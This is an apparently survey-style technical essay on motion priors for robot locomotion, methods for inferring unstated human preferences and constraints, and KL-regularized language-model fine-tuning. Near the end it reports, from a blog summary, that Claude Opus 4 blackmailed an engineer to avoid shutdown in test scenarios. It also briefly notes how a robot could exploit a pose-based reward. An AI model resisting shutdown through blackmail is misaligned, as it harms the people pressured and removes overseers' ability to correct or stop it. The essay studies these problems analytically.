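If relevance is learned from success, the task reward gains some control over the prior that is meant to restrain it. Suppose a movement's match score were its reward R. The prior would change from π₀ to one proportional to π₀ × exp(kR), and the best policy would be proportional to π₀ × exp(kR + R/β), which counts the reward twice. Keeping π₀ and lowering its weight β would give the same policy, so the prior would be weaker than the designer intended.

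Several safeguards limit this effect. The weights apply only to recordings, and the character's own movements always count as negative examples when the adapter trains. If the character learns to vibrate its legs for reward, the vibration can change the recordings' weights but can't become a target. The original discriminator also continues to train on all the recordings equally, and upper and lower limits on the new weights keep any recording from dominating or being ignored.

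The matching networks have a second training objective, which treats recordings as matches and the character's movements as mismatches. Without it, the movements the networks scored as suitable became less like the recordings, and the best match for a nearby target was an unnecessarily energetic clip.

The task can therefore choose among recorded movements but can't add new ones. The designer still loses some control, as a test with unbalanced data shows. When the experimenters included each walking clip 100 times, AMP's return for reaching a location fell by 11.5%, while the context-aware version's fell by only 2.8%. The smaller drop is an advantage if walking is common in the data by accident. But a designer might deliberately include mostly calm walking and a few sprints to keep a robot calm, and the method would let the task reward undo that choice.

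The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from relevance, because they measured task return rather than movement quality, and a looser prior would also raise the return. Shuffling the weights among the recordings slowed learning for dribbling, but the final return remained competitive. For dodging, shuffling made the results much more variable.

### A prior conditioned on the situation

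*FMP* uses recordings instead of reward to learn how movement depends on the situation. In its tennis task, the prior learns from 500 strokes reconstructed from video, each with the point of contact, the time until contact and the ball's direction off the racket. The prior therefore represents how players responded to balls similar to the incoming one.

The method uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into data along nearly straight paths. At each step, it blends the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with noise, and the frozen model turns the blend back into natural movement for that situation. The closer the robot's actual movement was to this corrected version, the higher the style reward. The reward works like a tracking reward, but nobody has to choose or time a clip.

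The experimenters trained AMP, SMP and FMP with and without this information about the ball. Every policy received the same task command as input, so any difference came from the reward. The table shows how often the robot struck the ball after the first stage of training, and the Fréchet distance from the recordings.

| Prior | Strikes, no context | Strikes, with context | Distance, no context | Distance, with context |
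|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 3% | 59% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| SMP | 2% | 80% | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| FMP | 7% | 81% | 32.3 | 14.5 |

With the task reward alone, the robot struck 8% of balls and its distance from the recordings was 311. A prior without context made its movement far more natural but no more successful. The robot rarely earned the hitting reward by chance, and the prior gave it no reason to swing at the right time. Adding context helped all three methods and mattered much more than the choice between SMP and FMP.

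Context also helped in a task with a less sparse reward, where the robot had to pick up a box, carry it and set it down at a goal. The robot succeeded in 43% of attempts with the task reward alone, 55% with an FMP prior that received no context, and 83% when the prior received the positions of the box and the goal.

Because the style reward compares the robot with an explicit movement, designers can also choose which parts of the body it covers. When it covered only the legs, the legs stayed close to the recorded motion, but the upper body's distance from that motion rose from 17 to 735. The robot still reached every goal, so the task reward did not keep the arms natural.

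The task reward does not affect which movements count as suitable under this kind of prior, which avoids the double counting described above. But the designers must decide what information about the situation matters, and must be able to extract it from the recordings. They must also decide how much noise to add. The more noise they add, the more the corrected movement depends on the situation rather than on what the robot already does.

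This choice affected whether the robot learned both strokes. The experimenters scored the imbalance between forehand and backhand from 0, when the robot played both equally well, to 1, when it played only one. The score was 0.24 with the most noise and 0.73 with the least. With little noise, a robot that answered a backhand command with a forehand was rewarded for improving its forehand, and most of these robots ended up playing mainly forehands.

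## Testing whether the missing constraints were recovered

Whether a robot's movement looks natural doesn't reliably show whether it meets the constraints people left unstated. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, two policies trained on human recordings were hard to tell apart by eye on a real robot, yet one used 16% less energy to walk forward. In *PP-Motion*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) found mismatches in both directions among computer-generated movements. One looked realistic, but a simulated body fell over when performing it. Another looked strange, but the body performed it without trouble.

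To find out whether a prior recovered a particular constraint, somebody has to name the constraint and measure it separately.

### Three kinds of constraint

Violating some constraints, such as not slipping or stamping, uses extra energy. An energy penalty can enforce these constraints without a separate term for each, as with the five quantities that Fu and colleagues monitored. But it encourages violations that save energy, such as over-extending the knees.

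Other constraints, such as those on posture, arm swing and rhythm, are visible in the recorded features. A tracking or style reward can supply these only if its inputs include the relevant quantity. AMP's discriminator, for example, receives no forces, so it has no direct measure of how hard a robot stamps, even though a bystander would hear it.

The remaining constraints depend on circumstances that the data never contained, such as a bystander or a fragile load. None of the three priors can supply these. Let c be the circumstance, and a and b two behaviours. If the prior doesn't take c into account, then

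π₀(a given c)/π₀(b given c) = π₀(a)/π₀(b).

Energy penalties, motion-capture rewards and learned style rewards depend on motor power, distance from a target pose and joint movement, which are the same for a given motion whether or not a person is nearby. A prior that favours walking straight on over stepping aside by 9 to 1 in an empty corridor therefore favours it by the same ratio when somebody is standing there.

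Adding the person's position to the discriminator's input doesn't solve this. If no recording includes a person, an ideal discriminator gives every movement near a person a style reward of zero, and a real one can only extrapolate.

Whether a constraint is visible can depend on the data. Recordings of people walking around each other would make keeping one's distance a visible constraint, much as the tennis recordings in *FMP* showed how players respond to a ball.

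### A procedure for the test

1. List the constraints before training, with a measure and a pass mark for each. A list written afterwards will mostly contain the faults that somebody happened to notice.
2. Train a baseline on the task reward alone, with the same terrain, joint limits and rules for ending a run. If the baseline already meets a constraint, the prior didn't supply it.
3. Measure each constraint with a quantity that training did not use. The style score from a policy's own discriminator fails this condition.
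4. Command tasks outside the data.
5. Keep training after the reward levels off, and repeat the measurements at intervals. An agent may be meeting a constraint only because it hasn't yet found a higher-scoring way to break it.
6. Look for ways to satisfy the prior without the intended behaviour. One method is to train many policies and watch those that score well on the prior but badly on the separate measures.

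The baseline is needed because a policy can perform its task well even when constraints are missing. *RuN* (2025) and *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) both include policies trained without recordings. These policies followed the commanded speed relatively accurately but moved very unnaturally.

With a baseline and a human reference value, one can calculate how much of the difference the prior removed:

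share recovered = (baseline − with prior) / (baseline − reference).

The passive-walking study reports how a robot divides its positive work among its leg joints. AMP closed 88% of the gap between the robot and the middle of the human range at the knee, and 14% at the ankle. At the hip, it widened the gap by 43%. An overall judgement of how human the walk looked would combine all three results.

The same study also shows why the later steps matter. Its recordings contained only forward walking, and the policy trained with AMP alone followed sideways commands poorly and used a lot of energy on them. In a separate test, the experimenters penalised positive work but left out a reward for progress in the commanded direction. Some robots then moved on one leg, far from the commanded speed, and others used much more energy to walk.

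### How people rate movement

If the missing constraint is that movement should look natural, the most direct test is to ask people whether it does. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people rate 1,000 five-second clips of humans and humanoid robots from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human). They converted every clip to the same plain body model so that raters judged the movement rather than the appearance.

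Real robots averaged 2.61 for walking, against 3.92 for people. The gap was wider for running (1.47 against 3.73) and widest for jumping (1.20 against 4.43). Even people averaged below 5, so the fair target for a robot is the human score. The conversion software was designed for human bodies, so it may have distorted some robot movements. A low score doesn't prove that a robot made the movement, since people imitating robots in a dance scored nearly the same as the robots.

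Collecting people's ratings of movement clips can take more than 500 hours, so researchers usually rely on automatic measures. *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (Voas, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared such measures with people's ratings of 1,400 clips, most of them generated by programs from written descriptions. Zhao and colleagues used people's choices between generated clips instead of ratings.

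| Automatic measure | Source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Foot skating | Zhao and colleagues | same choice in 52% of pairs (chance is 50%) |
| Joint position error | Zhao and colleagues | same choice in 63% of pairs |
| Network trained on people's choices | Zhao and colleagues | 85% of pairs, or 68% on a second set of clips |
| Joint position error | Voas and colleagues | correlation of 0.25 with naturalness |
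| Network fitted to ratings | Voas and colleagues | correlation of 0.53 with naturalness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five ways of prompting | Li and colleagues | rank correlation of 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Network trained on ratings | Li and colleagues | rank correlation of 0.68 |

Networks trained on human judgements agree with people most closely, but the drop from 85% to 68% shows that they can be less reliable on unfamiliar movement. Qwen3-VL-Plus, the other model that Li and colleagues prompted, gave nearly every clip the same score. Newer models have since replaced both of the models they prompted.

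The Fréchet distance, which *RuN* and *FMP* use to measure naturalness, did poorly in the comparison by Voas and colleagues. Its correlation with average naturalness was only −0.27, where a reliable measure would be close to −1. That figure comes from five sources of movement and one way of encoding it, so it is a reason for caution but does not show that the distance is unreliable in every use.

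Naturalness ratings can't replace physical measures either. Zhao and colleagues defined physical error as the difference between a movement and the closest version that a simulated body could perform. The network trained only on people's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with physical accuracy. Training on both people's choices and physical error raised this to 0.73 and barely changed the network's agreement with people.

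*Reality Check* (2026), a study of gestures made during speech, found that the effect of a movement on ratings of human-likeness depended on which avatar performed it. An audit should therefore show the movements of the baseline, the trained policy and a recorded person on the same avatar.

### What lies beneath the movement

A simulated body can closely match recorded human movement without matching the muscle activity that produced it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, trained a simulated body with 416 muscles to copy recorded movement. When it walked, its leg-joint angles had an average correlation of 0.90 with measurements from people, but copying movement alone did not reliably reproduce human muscle activity. Ahmad, Borden and Tucker (2026), in *Beyond Kinematics*, compared two simulators using the same human data. Joint movements were similar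 in both, but the correlation between simulated and recorded muscle activity was 0.40 in one and 0.11 in the other.

For robots, the hidden part includes how the legs absorb impacts. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, argue that AMP copies an animal's gait but misses its passive dynamics, such as the way freely moving joints soften a landing. They therefore added a reward for poses that absorb impacts well. For each pose, they compute Λ, the effective mass behind the foot when it hits the ground, and Λ_L, the effective mass if every joint were locked. The impact mitigation factor is

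ξ = det(I − ΛΛ_L⁻¹),

and the reward is −log(1 − ξ). Both masses are matrices, because a foot can hit the ground in different directions. In a single direction, a foot with an effective mass of 1 kilogram, or 4 with locked joints, has a ξ of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and earns 1.39. A leg that softens nothing earns zero.

The test ran in simulation on Husky v.2, a four-legged robot. Two policies used adversarial motion priors (AMP) with 4.5 seconds of dog movement, and two others used hand-written reward terms. The table gives the cost of transport on flat ground.

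| Reward | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| AMP and impact reward | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Hand-written terms | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hand-written terms and impact reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The impact reward lowered the cost in every case, by 3% to 20%. On rough ground, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 20%. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 32%, which doesn't appear in its table of costs.)

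These results support the impact reward more strongly than they support the argument about AMP. The hand-written policies improved too, so the policies that copied movement were not the only ones missing something. Policies trained with hand-written terms alone also used less energy than AMP policies with the impact reward, at every speed and on both terrains, although they received information about the body's velocity that the AMP policies lacked. Wang and colleagues report energy and joint torques but no landing forces, so they don't show directly that the robot landed more softly.

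The impact reward could be exploited because it depends on the robot's pose, not on what happens at landing. In the AMP version, it had a weight of 10, while the other terms could total at most 6. Once ξ exceeds 0.45, the impact reward is larger than the other terms combined, and a robot might collect it by holding a springy pose.

*ADP* builds dynamics into the prior. Its discriminator compares the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces on the feet, and which feet are touching the ground. The reference data came from an optimiser rather than from people, and was computed for a simplified body with a single rigid mass. The experimenters converted the same trajectories into full-body poses to train AMP for comparison.

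They then gave a simulated humanoid sudden pushes from four directions, each changing its speed by 3 metres per second. The humanoid stayed up in 91.4% of trials with ADP, 73.4% with AMP and 5.5% with the task reward alone. The average recovery time, which includes a fixed penalty for falls, was 2.48 seconds with ADP and 4.76 seconds with AMP. After one sideways push, the humanoid with AMP regained its commanded speed, but its body kept tilting by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds.

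The advantage depends heavily on the choice of features. Without the signal showing which feet are on the ground, ADP's success rate fell to 30.5%, and without angular momentum it fell to 45.3%. ADP compares eight time steps at once, and it did worse than AMP when it compared one, four or sixteen.

Recovery was partly a trained skill, because training already included pushes and the experimenters tuned the reward weights for recovery from them. This weakens the experiment as a test of unstated constraints. ADP also does nothing to make joint movement look natural, so the paper suggests combining it with a prior on visible movement.

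### An audit with a full cup

Suppose a humanoid has to carry a full cup five metres along a corridor, past a person, to a table. The task reward depends only on its speed towards the table. The designers can add an energy penalty, a tracking reward or a style reward. Their recordings show people walking alone with empty hands. Before training, they write this list.

| Constraint | Measure | Prior that could supply it |
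|---|---|---|
| Feet don't slip | distance each planted foot slides | energy penalty |
| No stamping | peak force on the ground | energy penalty, in part |
| Knees don't bend backwards | torque against the joint's stop | tracking or style reward |
| The walk looks human | ratings beside the baseline and a person | tracking or style reward |
| The cup doesn't spill | angle between the liquid's surface and the rim | none |
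| The person has enough room | smallest distance between robot and person | none |
| The person can tell where the robot is going | how early observers guess which side it will pass | none |
| The robot gives way if touched | peak force on a padded dummy | none |

The list includes predictability because, as *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues, people near a humanoid need to anticipate its goal and timing from its movement.

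The more closely the robot copies the recordings, the more it spills from the cup. If the cup has a radius of 4 centimetres and the liquid stands 1 centimetre below the rim, it spills when the surface tilts by about 14 degrees, which takes a steady horizontal acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. A hand that swings 20 centimetres each way, 0.9 times a second, reaches about 6.4 metres per second squared. That would tilt the surface by roughly 33 degrees, even if the wrist keeps the cup upright. The style reward therefore favours an arm swing that makes the cup spill.

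An energy penalty slightly discourages giving the person room. A path that veers 60 centimetres to the side by the halfway point and then returns is about 3% longer, so it uses about 3% more energy if the energy per metre stays the same.

To test whether the robot has learned to keep a comfortable distance from a person, the designers should run the same walk with and without the person in the corridor. The policy has to receive the person's position as an input, or it can't respond to it. If the robot passes at a comfortable distance but takes the same path when the corridor is empty, the distance was a coincidence, and moving the person half a metre will show this.

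The designers should also command a sudden stop, which the recordings don't contain. Stopping from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds tilts the liquid's surface by about 19 degrees, enough to spill it even if the robot has learned to hold its arm still. Then they should train for longer and measure everything again. A robot that kept clear of the person early in training may have done so only because it hadn't yet learned to walk straight.

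If the robot fails, the designers could record people carrying full cups past each other and give the discriminator the positions of the cup and the other person. The discriminator could then detect spilling and crowding, and the style reward could discourage them. The style reward would still not teach the robot to avoid obstacles missing from the recordings, such as a dog asleep in the corridor.

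## Inferring unstated preferences from people's surroundings and behaviour

Many unstated constraints are about what people want left alone rather than how a body should move, and motion data seldom covers them. A robot can look for these constraints in the state of a room, in the reward its designer wrote, and in the choices people make.

### Working backwards from a room

In Shah and colleagues' vase example, the robot's user, Alice, has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference in three steps.

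The first is a model of how Alice acts. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and the weights θ represent what Alice cares about. She takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. She therefore nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, and picks almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

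The second step is the likelihood of the room as the robot finds it. The robot never saw Alice act, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ given θ) = sum of p(τ given θ) over every past τ that ends in s₀.

In the third step, the robot searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely, taking into account a prior over them. It adds the resulting reward to λ times the reward Alice wrote, where λ sets how much her explicit instruction counts.

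Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives each crossing with probability 1/2, and five crossings with probability 1/32. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3 units, it survives each crossing with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, and five crossings with probability 0.78. So after five crossings, an intact vase is 25 times as likely if Alice cares about it. The ratio is only 1.9 after one crossing and about 630 after ten. The room gives no such evidence about carpets, because walking on a carpet leaves the room unchanged.

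### Results in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in simple grid worlds against three robots. The first followed the written reward alone. The second also had a penalty for any difference from the initial features, and the third had the written reward plus a penalty for making states unreachable.

| Test | Written reward only | Penalise any difference | Penalise lost options | Infer from the room |
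|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | fails | works | works | works |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples to harvest, no written task | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Train needs a battery, not in the written reward | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | works | works | fails |

The robot that penalised any difference broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up a battery to keep the train running, although Alice would have wanted it to. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences delivered the battery, but it also concluded that she disliked batteries. One battery was missing and the train was running, which fits both a dislike of batteries and a wish to keep the train running.

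The arithmetic above explains the failure with the distant vase. If none of Alice's sensible routes passes the vase, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing. When the robot treated Alice's starting point as unknown, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it then avoided breaking it.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. Assuming too short a period leaves it uncertain about her preferences, while assuming too long a period still works well for learning what to avoid, but not for learning tasks. For example, if the robot assumes Alice took 100 time steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she didn't want apples very much.

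These tests assumed that the robot knew the effect of every action, that people had supplied the relevant features, and that there were few enough states to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the last two assumptions by training networks to simulate backwards from the observed state and to find useful features. The method was applied to simulated bodies. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. Learning to leap took about 50 snapshots.

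Simulating the past added little for ordinary running. Given one snapshot of forward running, it scored 4,591, while rewarding states that resembled the snapshot scored 6,466. A policy trained on the true reward scored 13,236. For backward running, rewarding resemblance scored 12,443 and simulating the past scored 5,730. The snapshots include joint speeds, so they already show much of how the body is moving, which a photograph of a room would not.

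### Accidents, habits and other people's power

A room also contains things that nobody chose. A table may stand where the movers left it. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. Shah and colleagues note that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because no human effort put it there.

Effort is better evidence of what people want than neglect is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody must have arranged. Mistaking an accident for a preference also does little harm if the robot only leaves things alone. A robot that wrongly concludes that Bob likes his mess will fail to tidy it, which is a much smaller mistake than adding to it. The method is therefore safer for inferring what to leave alone than for inferring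 tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should act on inferred tasks, since it might do one of them instead of what Alice asked.

Other people's power is harder to allow for. Suppose a tenant's walls are bare because the landlord forbids nails. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, corrections, written rewards and the state of a room alike, as choices from a set of options. The probability of choosing c is

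exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′,

where r is the person's reward and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If bare walls were the only option, this probability is 1 whatever the tenant likes, and the walls are no evidence of taste. If the robot wrongly assumes that the tenant could have hung pictures, it will infer a dislike of pictures. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get the set of options wrong when nobody states it.

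Lindner and colleagues concede that their model attributes the whole environment to one person, although many people shape it and constrain one another. They expect that accounting for this will require new algorithms. But no algorithm can tell preferences from constraints from the room alone, because a tenant who dislikes pictures and one who is not allowed to hang them can both have bare walls. The robot needs other information, such as the lease or an answer from the tenant.

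### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward is also something a person chose, usually with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat it as evidence about the reward the designer intended. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

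p(written reward given intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well a robot trained on the written reward would do in that environment, judged by the intended reward. The robot applies Bayes' rule to find which intended rewards fit the one it received.

In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot later has to cross a map that is 5% lava, which Alice forgot might exist. On the training map, a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of whether she would want the robot to avoid lava.

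Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1. A shortcut takes 10 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes 14. The robot considers three possible values for a step on lava, not counting the 0.1 penalty.

| Value of lava | Short cut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −6.0 | −1.4 |
| 0, as written | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| +5 | 4.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Worst case | −6.0 | −1.4 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the shortcut. So does one that averages over the three possibilities, because the good and bad values cancel. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the robot also plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of planning, and their robot takes the detour.

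Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the table, the value of ordinary ground is certain and the value of lava is uncertain. If the robot instead fixed the value of lava and treated ordinary ground as uncertain, planning for the worst case could keep it on the lava. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the robot's average behaviour on the training map worked best.

In simulation, the cautious robot avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. It did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target. A classifier that was never trained on lava may label some of it as target, and the robot then plans with the wrong label.

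Like a learned style reward, this caution rules out good things just because they are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask its designer about such cases. The method also assumes that the candidate rewards include one close to the intended reward.

### Inferring what is forbidden

A robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether people avoided something because it was forbidden or because they had no reason to do it. But if the robot knows what a person was trying to achieve, it can look for better options that the person passed up. Suppose Alice wants only to reach the door quickly, but takes a 12-step route when an 8-step one exists. Something on the shorter route must be off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer constraints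 from expert demonstrations in this way.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the argument to produce examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to perform it. They train a network to predict the effects of actions, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulate the results. They treat a changed run as forbidden if it would earn more than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward. The proof is that if the better run were allowed, the expert's run would not have been the best one allowed.

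In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the new method's inferred forbidden areas and the true ones averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. Two earlier methods scored 0.425 and 0.379, although they also received runs that might break the rules. The test was easier than a real application in one respect, because every method marked 15% of the map as forbidden and so didn't have to work out how much was off limits. In five harder simulated control tasks, the new method spent 35% to 97% less time breaking constraints than the earlier method that had scored 0.425 in the mazes.

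The argument fails if the robot is wrong about the person's goal. If Alice took the longer route to look out of the window, the robot will conclude that an empty patch of floor is forbidden. The argument also depends on the expert being close to optimal. When Zhang and colleagues estimated a single position limit whose true value was −3.0, they got −2.98 for one simulated robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

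Even a perfect expert leaves some of the forbidden area uncertain. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) proves that if a body can move at most a distance d per time step, demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, to a depth of d. To be certain that a particular state is forbidden, the robot must already know that every other state on a better path the expert didn't take is safe. Uncertainty about the interior doesn't matter if the robot has to cross the outer layer to get there, but a robot that can move farther than d in one step could skip that layer and land inside.

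The inferred constraint can also depend on the demonstrator's body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. A car heading straight for a tree at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so safe demonstrations never show it any closer at that speed. A heavier car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres. If it relied on the constraint inferred from the first car, it would treat 30 metres as safe and hit the tree.

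Recent work tries to relax some of these requirements. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates how safe unfamiliar states are instead of recovering the constraints. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that existing methods need to separate the task from safety in advance, and instead learns from human preferences that mix the two.

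### Putting preferences into words

All these methods can leave the inferred preference as a set of numbers. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to write the preference down in words first. Their benchmark has 290 household preferences: 75 about details of an action, such as how full to fill a cup, 135 about choices, such as where to put fruit, and 80 about the order of tasks. The agent receives three unlabelled demonstrations and then a vague instruction in a new scene. The main experiments use only the preferences about choices and order.

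The 2026 revision tests several language models, some on video and others on text logs of the demonstrated actions. The table gives the average number of edits needed to turn a model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans average about 16 actions for choices and 36 for order.

| Model and input | Plan directly | Name the preference, then plan | Receive the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
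| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 14.1 | 8.2 | 4.7 |

Naming the preference first roughly halved these models' error. When they received the correct preference, they planned choices almost perfectly, with fewer than 0.2 edits on average, so most of their difficulty with choices was in working out what the person wanted.

Asking a model to consider the preference without writing it down brought most of the benefit. For Gemini, this alone cut the error from 16.6 to 10.1, and writing the preference down cut it further to 8.2 in that comparison. The prompt for naming a preference also listed every possible answer, so the model had to recognise the preference rather than formulate it, as a robot in a real home would have to do without such a list.

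Xu and colleagues also conclude that preferences stated in words transfer to new scenes better than implicit imitation does. Their evidence is the percentage of cases in which models named the right preference.

| Model and preference | Same room | New scene | New scene, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (text), choices | 95.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (text), order | 86.9 | 78.0 | 18.7 |
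| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video), choices | 65.9 | 63.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video), order | 68.2 | 52.1 | 14.3 |

For the order of tasks, the video model lost 16 points in a new scene and the text model lost 9. For choices, they lost about the same. But both models had to name the preference, so these results compare video with text as inputs, not stating a preference with imitating it. The planning results are better evidence for the conclusion, because those tests used new scenes and models did better when they named the preference. But they don't show whether naming it helps more in a new scene than in a familiar one.

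The demonstrations were also unusually clean because a program generated each one from a chosen preference, so none showed a lapse or an action dictated by a landlord's rules. The last column shows how much a model can guess without evidence about the person. GPT-5.5 correctly guessed most choices from the instruction and scene alone, but seldom guessed the order in which someone likes to do things.

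This suggests that a prior should be made explicit when a short sentence can capture it, such as "wash fruit before cutting it". A sentence leaves out the lighting and furniture of the room where the robot learned the rule, and a person can read and correct it. How far a knee bends at each moment of a stride is much harder to put into words, so recordings remain the better source for it. Code is another explicit form. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to infer a reward from demonstrations and write it as a program that people can inspect.

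### Asking about the guess

Once a robot can state its guess, it can ask whether the guess is right. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, propose a way to keep the number of questions small. They assume that people don't mention what they think will happen anyway. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may expect to cross the river and pass through the city centre, because she doesn't know about the metro. The robot knows about the metro and could take her underground, so she would miss the river and the city centre she hoped to see.

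The robot lists the places that the tourist probably assumes every route passes through. It includes them all if it can, and asks her only when they conflict. Suppose no available route includes both the bridge and the market square, and the robot estimates a 20% chance that she wants the bridge and an 80% chance that she wants the square. If it asks about the bridge first and she says no, it can take her through the square without another question. It needs a second question only if she says yes, so it asks 1.2 questions on average, compared with 1.8 if it starts with the square.

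Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognise what they want when the robot names it, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. The robot must also have the right place on its list, because it can't ask about an expectation it never considered.

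## Pretrained language models as priors on behaviour

Many everyday expectations appear in writing but not in recordings of movement. People write about broken vases, rude replies and unkept promises. A language model learns to predict such text, and its developers then train it further on a reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Human text therefore serves the same purpose for a language model as motion capture does for a robot, making some behaviour likely before any reward is applied.

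### Human text in place of recordings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Let π₀ be the pretrained model, π the model in training and β the price of departing from π₀. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL penalty amounts to changing the reward for a reply x to

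r(x) + β(log π₀(x) − log π(x)).

The second part has the same form as the ideal logarithmic style reward for a robot, with π₀ in place of the recordings. A language model computes the probability of any text directly, so this prior needs no discriminator.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be a fault even if the reward were perfect, because a model asked for a poem would write the same one every time. They cite work on translation, summaries, stories and code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent, less varied or more repetitive. Fluency and variety are constraints the reward leaves out, much as a calm gait is for a robot rewarded only for moving at a set speed.

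The reward is a rough guide. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, two annotators agreed on which text was better about 70% of the time.

### Where the parallel breaks down

The designers of a walking robot can choose clips of people walking well, but text written by people includes lies, threats and abuse, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too. A KL penalty preserves the prior's odds between equally rewarded behaviours, so it also preserves bad conduct that is rewarded as highly as good conduct. If the pretrained model writes a misleading answer 1 time in 50, and the reward model scores misleading and honest answers the same, the fine-tuned model will still write a misleading answer 1 time in 50.

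Korbak and colleagues describe a stricter option for faults that a program can recognise, such as swearing. It multiplies the prior probability of each text by 0 if the text contains a curse and by 1 otherwise, then rescales. (The published formula swaps the 0 and the 1 by mistake.) This removes every text that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The method can't rule out all misleading answers, because nobody has a program that recognises every one.

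In fictional test scenarios, the AI company Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did so in 96% of runs, according to a blog summary by ice-ice-bear (2026). Anthropic considered two explanations: faulty rewards had reinforced the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and later training had failed to suppress it. By ice-ice-bear's account, the company settled on the pretrained model as the source. If that is right, holding the model closer to its pretrained state would have made the behaviour worse.

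Long tasks cause a different difficulty, which is that the pretrained model has to extrapolate, because few people have written about the exact situation an agent reaches after hundreds of steps. The Bayesian formula still applies, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole course of action instead of a single reply.

Small departures from the reference policy also add up. If the reference policy gives an event probability p, a policy that makes the event certain must have a KL divergence from it of at least −log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An agent that diverges by an average of 0.01 nats per step accumulates 10 nats over a thousand steps, which is enough for it to always take a course of action that the reference policy would take about once in 22,000 attempts.

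### Rare errors with enormous scores

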